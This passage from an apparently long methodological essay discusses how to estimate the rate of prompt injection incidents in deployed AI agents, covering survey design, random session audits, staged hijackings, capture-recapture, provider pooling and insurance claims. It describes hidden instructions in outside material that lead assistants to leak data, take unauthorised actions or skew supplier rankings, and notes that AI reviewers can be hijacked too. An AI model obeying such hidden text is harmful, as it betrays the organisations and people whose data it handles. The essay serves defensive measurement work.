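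Even if every answer is accurate, a survey can give the wrong rate when affected firms are more or less likely to respond than others. If they were five times as likely to take part, a true rate of 2% would become about 9% in the sample. Florêncio and Herley suspect this kind of bias in a 2007 Gartner phishing survey, which gave a rate about ten times higher than estimates from other methods. DSIT has the opposite concern, that badly hit organisations may decline to take part, though it has no direct evidence of this. Either bias could affect a survey about agent security, because a manager who has just dealt with an incident may be keen to discuss it, but the company's lawyers may tell them not to.

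ServiceNow's 88% may well be a fairly accurate measure of how many firms had an incident of some kind. Such incidents are evidently common among firms with hundreds of agents, so if only 5% of unaffected firms said yes by mistake, nearly all of the yeses in the poll would be correct. But the figure doesn't show how many firms had a prompt injection incident. A question limited to prompt injection would address this, but it would be much more vulnerable to false answers because those incidents are rarer.

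### A better question

A questionnaire could reduce the false yeses by describing the event in ordinary words, ruling out the commonest mistakes and asking how the company knows. For example:

1. In the past 12 months, did your organisation use any AI system that reads material from outside, such as incoming email, web pages or suppliers' documents? (Yes / No / Don't know)
2. In the past 12 months, did you discover a case in which instructions hidden in such material changed what the AI system did? Please leave out security tests, attacks that the system ignored, and mistakes that had no hostile text behind them. (Yes / No, although we checked / We haven't checked / We checked but couldn't tell)
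3. What happened as a result? (Information left the organisation / The system took an action nobody had authorised / The system gave a wrong or biased answer / Something stopped it before it had any effect)
4. How do you know that the hidden instructions were the cause? (We found the text and have a record of what the system did / We found the text only / We had an alert only / Other)
5. How many separate cases did you discover, and when did each one begin?
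6. Roughly how many tasks did these AI systems carry out in the past 12 months?

The second question asks when the company discovered the case because discovery can take a long time. Companies in IBM's study took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, according to Baker Donelson. If every incident took six months to notice, a survey about incidents that began in the past year would miss half of them, even if companies eventually found them all. Researchers could later use the starting dates from the fifth question to assign cases to the right year.

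Surveys could offer "No, and we checked" and "We haven't checked" as separate answers, so that companies without logs aren't counted as having had no incidents. If 700 of 1,000 firms hadn't checked, the incident rate would cover only the other 300. Those 300 would probably have better security than average, so their rate shouldn't be applied to the rest.

The fourth question would probably make the biggest difference. Researchers could report cases supported by both the hostile text and a record of the system's behaviour separately from cases based only on an alert. They could also ask about a plausible but invented attack. The number of firms that claimed to have suffered it would give a rough idea of how many respondents say yes regardless of what happened, but not of how many confuse a real injection with an ordinary malfunction.

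If these changes cut the false yeses from 5% to 0.5% and everything else stayed the same, a true rate of 2% would produce about 11 yeses, six of them correct. A true rate of 10% would produce about 35, so researchers could at least tell the two rates apart. The survey would still miss 14 of the 20 affected firms in the first case and 70 of the 100 in the second, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, however the questions are worded.

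## Studies that could estimate the missing rate

To count unnoticed incidents, researchers have to search companies' records, or plant test cases and see how many the companies detect. They could also learn more from the cases that AI providers, customers and insurers already know about. No one appears to have published a prompt injection rate from any of the study designs below. The inputs to the calculations are invented unless the text names a source.

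### Auditing past sessions at random

The most direct design is an audit. A company draws sessions at random from its complete list, and reviewers read the full record of each one, including everything the model received, its tool calls and its answer. They look for instructions hidden in outside material, then check whether the assistant followed them and whether that caused harm. The share of sampled sessions in which such harm occurred estimates $p_{\text{meet}} \times p_{\text{comply}} \times p_{\text{harm}}$, so the company doesn't have to measure the three factors separately.

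Suppose the reviewers check 30,000 sessions and find no incidents. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ sessions is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 30,000 sessions, the 95% upper bound is therefore 1 in 10,000. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug researchers use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had.

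At the invented valve manufacturer, which runs a million sessions a year, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 incidents a year, or about two a week. The worked example at the start assumed one incident every four years, and this audit couldn't distinguish between those rates. Putting an upper limit of one in a million on the rate would take about 3 million clean sessions, or three years of the company's use.

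These figures assume that reviewers recognise every incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone reading a trial that reported no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If reviewers catch only a share $s$ of incidents, the bound becomes $3/(ns)$. At 60%, the company would need 5 million sessions with no detected incidents to bound the rate at one in a million, and reading them at five minutes each would take about 230 person-years.

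Even 60% may be optimistic. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, and had two people independently check 80 test conversations for defects. One flagged 15 conversations and the other 9, with 8 in common, so the second reviewer missed nearly half of what the first flagged. The defects were ordinary faults, such as a wrong shopping cart, and nobody had tried to hide them.

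An audit also requires that the records still exist. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify fields for tool calls or for what an agent writes to its memory, and that six months may be too short to catch an attack that builds up slowly. A company could draw its sample every week and preserve only those sessions, which would be much cheaper than keeping everything.

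### Sampling the riskiest sessions more heavily

An injection can cause a leak or an unauthorised action only in sessions where the assistant reads something from outside the company and then does something with effects beyond the conversation, such as sending an email or changing an order. Most sessions don't meet these conditions. If 5% do, a bound of $3/n$ among them is a bound of $0.05 \times 3/n$ among all sessions, so the company needs only a twentieth as many reviews for the same bound.

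| Clean sessions needed to bound the rate at one in a million | Reviewers catch everything | Reviewers catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from all sessions | 3 million | 5 million |
| Drawn only from the risky 5% | 150,000 | 250,000 |

The company should include sessions that use stored notes in the risky group, because an assistant can act on hostile text that it saved in an earlier session. It should also count web requests that an answer triggers as outward actions, because EchoLeak got data out through Copilot's answer without sending an email.

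An injection can skew a ranking of suppliers without any outward action, so the company also has to sample the other 95% of sessions, though more thinly, and weight each incident by the number of sessions it represents. If reviewers read 25,000 of the 50,000 risky sessions and 5,000 of the other 950,000, an incident in the first group counts as 2 and one in the second counts as 190. Without these weights, the estimated rate would be far too high, because risky sessions are overrepresented in the sample. Even if reviewers found no incidents among the 5,000, the upper bound for the second group would be about 570 per million of all sessions, so the audit would reveal little about skewed rankings.

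The closest published precedent seems to be at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Each day, it draws a random sample that favours widely viewed and risky items, has an AI model label them, and reweights the results. Using a risk score to choose items increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. The score isn't used to decide whether an item is a violation, and every item has some chance of selection, however low its score. A company that used its injection detector to score items would also need to give every item some chance of selection, or the audit would skip the attacks that the detector misses.

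Favouring risky items too strongly can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting items by the score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%, but weighting them by the score's fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself. The estimate then depended too heavily on a few items with very large weights.

Pinterest also has many more cases than an audit for prompt injection, which might not find one in a year. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in a violation rate. By the paper's approximation, that requires the equivalent of about 500 to 900 violations in each day's sample.

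### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

If reviewers recognise a share $s$ of true incidents and wrongly flag a share $f$ of harmless sessions, the share of sessions they flag is $m = sp + f(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true rate. Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening:

$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose reviewers flag 80 of 100,000 risky sessions, catching 60% of incidents and wrongly flagging 0.05% of harmless sessions. The formula gives 50 incidents. Reviewers caught 30 of them, and the other 50 flags were false. As with automatic detectors, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate changes the estimate a lot. A rate of 0.03% would give 83 incidents, and 0.09% would give −17.

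Measuring a rate of 0.05% to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 190,000 sessions that the company knows to be harmless. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that in surveys of COVID-19 infection, the estimator often gives negative results and treats the test's error rates as exact, even though researchers have to estimate them from data.

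The formula fails when $s = f$ because it divides by zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that a test gives no information about the true rate if it flags true and harmless cases equally often. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction is already unstable when $s$ and $f$ are close. Competent reviewers should have an $s$ well above $f$. Their problem is the numerator, because $m$ is barely larger than $f$ when the event is rare.

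The correction also can't recover anything from a detector that never flags a session, because with $m = 0$ the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is. In one batch of 100 test conversations with the ordering agent, human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the automated pass/fail check flagged none. Zhang and colleagues traced the fault to how the system was put together. In a set of 220 conversations, an AI reviewer had described suspected bugs in 125, but the automated check never used its notes. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. A company should therefore test the sensitivity of the whole process that produces its count, not just the model that reads the sessions.

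The easiest way to deal with false positives is to investigate every flagged session until little doubt remains, which is practical when there are only 80. Once $f$ is close to zero, the company can correct the count by dividing the confirmed cases by $s$. To measure $s$, it can mix staged hijackings into the sessions that reviewers check. If the reviewers find 30 of 50, the estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 74%. This estimate could be too high, because real attackers may hide their text better than the staff who staged the cases.

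An AI reviewer could do the first reading. Pinterest's labelling cost fell by about 95% when it switched from people to AI models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a version of the Rogan–Gladen correction with a confidence interval, and a method for choosing the hand-checked examples that makes the interval narrower. However, an AI reviewer has to read the same hostile text as the assistant, so a paragraph that hijacked the assistant might also hijack the reviewer. At a minimum, the reviewer should have no tools, and the staged cases should include text addressed to the reviewer.

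### Planting harmless instructions

With a company's permission, researchers could also attack its deployed assistants. They would send the assistants ordinary-looking documents that contain harmless instructions, such as adding a certain reference number to a draft order, without telling the security team when the documents will arrive. They would record how often the assistants obey, how often staff notice, and how often they identify the cause. This would measure $p_{\text{comply}}$, $p_{\text{detect}}$ and $p_{\text{attribute}}$ in the company's own setup. It couldn't measure $p_{\text{meet}}$, because the researchers decide how many of these documents to send.

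Suppose assistants follow 12 of 200 planted instructions and staff notice 3 of those 12. The compliance rate is 6%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 10%. The detection rate is 25%, but its interval is about 5% to 57% because it is based on only 12 cases. If the same companies had found 25 real incidents that year, the true number could be from about 44 to 450. Estimating the detection rate to within ten percentage points would take about 72 obeyed instructions, or 1,200 planted ones.

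Those intervals assume that the 200 tests are independent. If all 12 successes occurred at one company with a badly configured assistant, the results would reveal little about the others. Sending 10 documents to each of 20 companies would be better than sending 100 to each of two.

The main bias comes from using harmless instructions. A model may add a reference number but refuse to send price lists to a stranger, which would make the compliance estimate too high. Staff are less likely to notice a stray reference number than a missing payment, which would make the detection estimate too low. Researchers could reduce both problems by planting instructions to send fake price lists to an address they control.

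Companies already test their employees with fake phishing emails. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers encourage or require regular simulated attacks on their customers' AI systems. These tests would be more useful for estimating incident rates if the testers also recorded whether anyone at the company noticed the attack.

### Comparing two lists of cases

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Researchers could do the same with two independent lists of incidents. Suppose an AI provider knows of 40 incidents among a group of customers, the customers themselves know of 25, and 10 are on both lists. The provider has found 10 of the customers' 25 cases, or 40%. If it has found 40% of all cases, the total is

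$$\frac{40 \times 25}{10} = 100$$

The two lists contain 55 different cases, so another 45 would be missing from both. With only ten matches, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise. A standard version of the formula for small samples gives a total of 96 cases, with a 95% interval of about 60 to 130.

Some incidents are easier for everyone to see, which can cause a larger error. Suppose 250 incidents actually occurred, of which 50 were conspicuous, such as deleted files, and 200 were quiet, such as copied price lists. The provider finds 60% of the conspicuous ones and the customers find 30%, but each finds only 5% of the quiet ones.

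| | True total | Provider finds | Customers find | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 30 | 15 | 9 |
| Quiet | 200 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| All | 250 | 40 | 25 | 9.5 |

The formula gives 105, less than half the true number. The conspicuous cases produce nearly all of the overlap, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. If neither side could find a certain kind of incident, such as a slightly skewed ranking, the estimate would leave it out.

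Researchers could make separate estimates for conspicuous and quiet cases, but in this example they would expect an average of only 0.5 matches among the quiet ones. A third list, perhaps from an insurer, would show whether cases on two lists were unusually likely to be on the third. The estimate can also be too high if the provider and a customer describe the same incident so differently that nobody matches their records. If researchers recognise only 8 of the 10 matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 125.

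The same method can estimate how many defective conversations the reviewers in an audit missed. Of the two who read the ordering agent's conversations, one flagged 15 and the other flagged 9, including 8 that both flagged. This gives an estimate of 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 conversations with defects, compared with the 16 they flagged between them. The two numbers would also be this close if both reviewers had missed defects that are hard for anyone to see.

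### Pooling counts from AI providers

A few AI companies could supply counts for much of the economy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. These providers can already see which tools an agent calls, how often it takes high-impact actions and how often their own safeguards block a request. Using the same definitions, each provider would count the sessions in which an agent read outside material and the confirmed incidents among them. Researchers could then pool the counts and correct for incidents that the providers missed to estimate the rate per session.

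Providers could pool their incident counts without revealing them to each other. Each provider would split its count into random numbers that add up to it and give one to each participant. Each participant would then publish the sum of the numbers it received, and together these sums would reveal only the overall total. The providers could add a small random error to the total to hide whether any particular customer had an incident. An error of about 10 would matter little in a total of several hundred but could exceed the count for a small sector.

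Even a complete count of confirmed incidents across the industry would need a second study to estimate what share of incidents providers detect. If providers confirmed 50 incidents in 10 billion sessions, the raw rate would be one in 200 million. If planted tests showed that providers detect 2% of incidents, the corrected rate would be one in 4 million, the same as in the worked example. But if the tests could only narrow the detection rate to between 1% and 4%, the corrected rate would be between one in 2 million and one in 8 million.

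Providers would also tend to count how often the model obeyed an injected instruction rather than how often harm resulted, because they can see the model's request to send an email but usually can't see whether the customer's mail gateway blocked it. The confirmed cases would exclude customers who don't allow the provider to store their data, and those customers may differ from the rest.

Another obstacle could be that companies don't publish the rates they measure. Pinterest has measured its rates daily for over a year but keeps the absolute rates for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can see only relative changes. An AI provider would have at least as much reason to publish a falling trend without the rate itself.

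A trend in publicly reported incidents can mislead if the share of incidents that become public changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares an index of AI incidents of all kinds with an index of AI use, and finds that the ratio fell by more than 80% between 2023 and 2025. According to the report, the fall is consistent with AI systems becoming more reliable, but the ratio can't give an absolute rate, and underreporting probably grew. If the share of incidents that became public had fallen from 10% to 2%, the ratio would have dropped by 80% even with no change in reliability.

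### A standing panel of companies

A panel study could directly measure how many companies have incidents each year, which insurers need to know. Researchers would randomly recruit companies that use agents, set up the same logging at each one, and count sessions and incidents every quarter. The UK government's breach survey, which interviews a random sample of businesses, shows that random recruitment is feasible, though logging demands much more of a company than a phone interview.

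Suppose the panel has 400 companies that average 0.25 incidents a year and detect a quarter of those incidents. About 24 companies would report at least one incident in the first year. If researchers knew the detection rate exactly, they could estimate the true average at between 0.16 and 0.37 incidents per company. If they instead used the planted test's interval for the detection rate, 5% to 57%, the range would widen to at least 0.1 to 1.1. At that point, money would be better spent on more planted tests than on more companies.

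The main bias is self-selection. Companies that agree to outside logging probably have better security than average, and they may improve it further because they know they are being watched. Researchers could compare basic facts about the companies that agree and those that refuse, such as size and number of agents, but they couldn't compare incidents.

A panel that follows the same companies over time can also show whether incidents rose only because use did. If 50 companies double their sessions and their incidents double too, the rate per session hasn't changed. In a survey that interviews different companies every year, the same rise in incidents could come from the change in companies.

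### Confidential reports

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports of mistakes that people would rather not publicise, and protects the identity of those who send them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence that such schemes have made flying safer, and suggests a similar anonymous database for AI at NIST, the US standards agency. An employee could report that an assistant had followed hidden text, and NIST would remove the company's name before sharing the account.

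Such a scheme would be good at explaining how attacks work but poor at estimating how common they are. As with public reports, researchers wouldn't know what share of incidents they were seeing. Sixty reports would mean 2,400 incidents if one in 40 reached the agency, and 12,000 if one in 200 did. Drug regulators face the same problem with voluntary reports of side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using such reports to determine how common a side effect is.

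The reports would be more informative if companies also sent in a form when they had checked and found nothing. *Missing data as data* uses burglary as an example. If 99% of a town's residents say they haven't had a burglary, burglary is at least rare there, but hearing the same from only 10% shows much less. If 300 randomly chosen companies checked their sessions and all returned clean forms, at most about 1% of similar companies would have had an incident that such a check could find. A missing form wouldn't count as evidence.

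Confidential reports could also serve as one of the two lists in an overlap estimate, if they contained enough detail to match cases. The agency would have to do the matching before it deleted everything that identifies the company. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* doubts that voluntary schemes will ever capture embarrassing near misses, and cites evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information. It therefore favours mandatory disclosure of severe incidents.

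### Insurance claims

Insurers have a reason to investigate losses and know how many customers they have, so claims could give a rate of expensive incidents per company-year. If 2,000 companies held policies that explicitly cover prompt injection and four made a valid claim in a year, the rate would be one claim per 500 company-years, with a 95% interval of about one in 200 to one in 1,800. If only one incident in 20 cost more than the deductible, those four claims would represent about 80 incidents, or one per 25 company-years.

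It is hard to work out how many policies belong in the denominator. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* explains that most AI risk falls under "silent coverage", meaning that existing cyber, professional or general liability policies may pay for AI losses without mentioning AI. An insurer might record the theft of a customer list as an ordinary cyber claim.

Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from those policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the US, introduced forms in January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Several large insurers have filed their own versions, and US regulators have approved over 80% of such forms so far. If insurers added an exclusion to half of all policies next year, paid claims could fall by half even if the number of attacks stayed constant. Researchers would have to count only the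 policies that cover these attacks.

A few specialist insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI, with limits of up to $50 million. Claims on these policies would be easier to interpret, but companies that expect trouble may be the most likely to buy them, which would raise the rate estimated from claims. Insurers may also lower that estimate by rejecting applicants with the weakest security. No insurer appears to have published a count of prompt injection claims.

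*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that until claims data build up, insurers test each customer's system to estimate how often it fails. Such tests are a sensible way to compare customers. But for prompt injection, they again measure only how often a system complies with hostile text, so an insurer would still have to guess how much hostile text each customer receives.

In the Closed Claims Project, insurers pooled sensitive data on malpractice claims involving anaesthesia, which helped improve practice and sharply reduce deaths. The insurance report finds that US competition law isn't a barrier to pooling AI claims, and that the main obstacle is insurers' reluctance to share data that might help them set better prices. It recommends making a structured technical report a condition for settling large claims. That would raise $p_{\text{attribute}}$ for the costliest incidents, since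 a company would have to trace the cause to get its money. It also recommends that regulators require insurers to tell them how many AI policies are in force. If regulators published the totals, researchers would have the denominator.

### Privacy, legal risk and attackers' reactions

Sessions contain employees' messages, customers' details and trade secrets, so few companies would let outsiders read thousands of them. Instead, a company's own reviewers can read the sessions and share only the counts, while outside researchers choose the sample and supply the staged cases. The researchers would have to trust the company's count of real incidents, but they could check how many of the staged cases its reviewers caught. If the reviewers missed most of those, a report of zero real incidents would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

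A more serious objection is that an audit creates legal risk. Finding leaked personal data can start a 72-hour deadline for notifying a privacy regulator, and the findings could become evidence in a lawsuit. A company can avoid both by not doing the audit. Regulators could promise lower fines for leaks that a company discovers through an audit, but they shouldn't waive the duty to tell customers whom a leak puts at high risk. Without some protection, the companies that volunteer will mostly be those that expect to find nothing, and the estimated rate will be too low.

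A company can consent to planted instructions on its own behalf, but the assistant's vendor may forbid attacks on its product, and people whose data appear in the same session haven't consented. Testers should therefore use fake records and get the vendor's permission. They should also tell staff that tests will happen at some point in the year, even though this will make staff more alert and may inflate the detection rate.

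An audit of last year's sessions measures what attackers did before they knew about the audit, but they can make its result outdated by changing their methods. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, to sophisticated attacks on AI models. If phishing and password theft became harder, the rate of prompt injection could rise quickly, so researchers should repeat the audit every few months. They should also keep their exact selection rules private, because an attacker who knew that reviewers concentrated on outgoing emails could switch to manipulating rankings.

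### The cheapest first study

An audit of risky sessions, combined with planted instructions at the same companies, would probably give a usable interval at the lowest cost. Suppose 20 companies each select 2,500 sessions at random from the 5% in which an assistant read outside material and then acted outward. Reading all 50,000 at five minutes each would take a little over two person-years, and less if an AI reviewer did the first pass. The reviewers also receive 50 staged hijackings and find 30 of them. If they find no real incident, the upper bound on leaks and unauthorised actions is

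$$0.05 \times \frac{3}{50{,}000 \times 0.6} = 5 \text{ per million sessions}$$

If the reviewers' true sensitivity is 45%, the low end of its interval, the bound is about 7 per million.

That would be precise enough to show whether a company like the valve manufacturer should expect 0.25 incidents a year (with ten hostile sessions) or 25 (with a thousand). If the 20 companies resembled the manufacturer and all the incidents were leaks or unauthorised actions, the audit would find about 15 incidents if the rate were 25 a year, and would have about an 86% chance of finding none if it were 0.25.

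The 200 planted instructions would also provide an estimate of how often staff notice a successful attack. The companies could use that estimate to correct their incident counts, then compare the corrected counts with the audit. If the results differed by a factor of ten, the researchers would know before paying for a larger study that at least one of their assumptions was wrong.

The 20 companies would be volunteers, so the interval would describe only them. Pooled counts from providers would be the best next step, because they cover far more companies and the first study would already have tested a common definition of an incident. A random panel would reduce volunteer bias more, but it would cost much more. Insurers and regulators could add a prompt injection category to their forms now, since that costs little and the data will take years to build up.

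Skewed recommendations need to be studied separately. Suppose assistants read outside material without taking any external action in 30% of sessions, and reviewers recognise only one skewed ranking in ten. Bounding the rate of such cases at 5 per million would then require reviewing 1.8 million sessions without finding one. It would take much less work to plant hidden text in test quotations and compare the assistant's rankings with and without it. That would measure how often hidden text changes a ranking, but not how often real suppliers try it.
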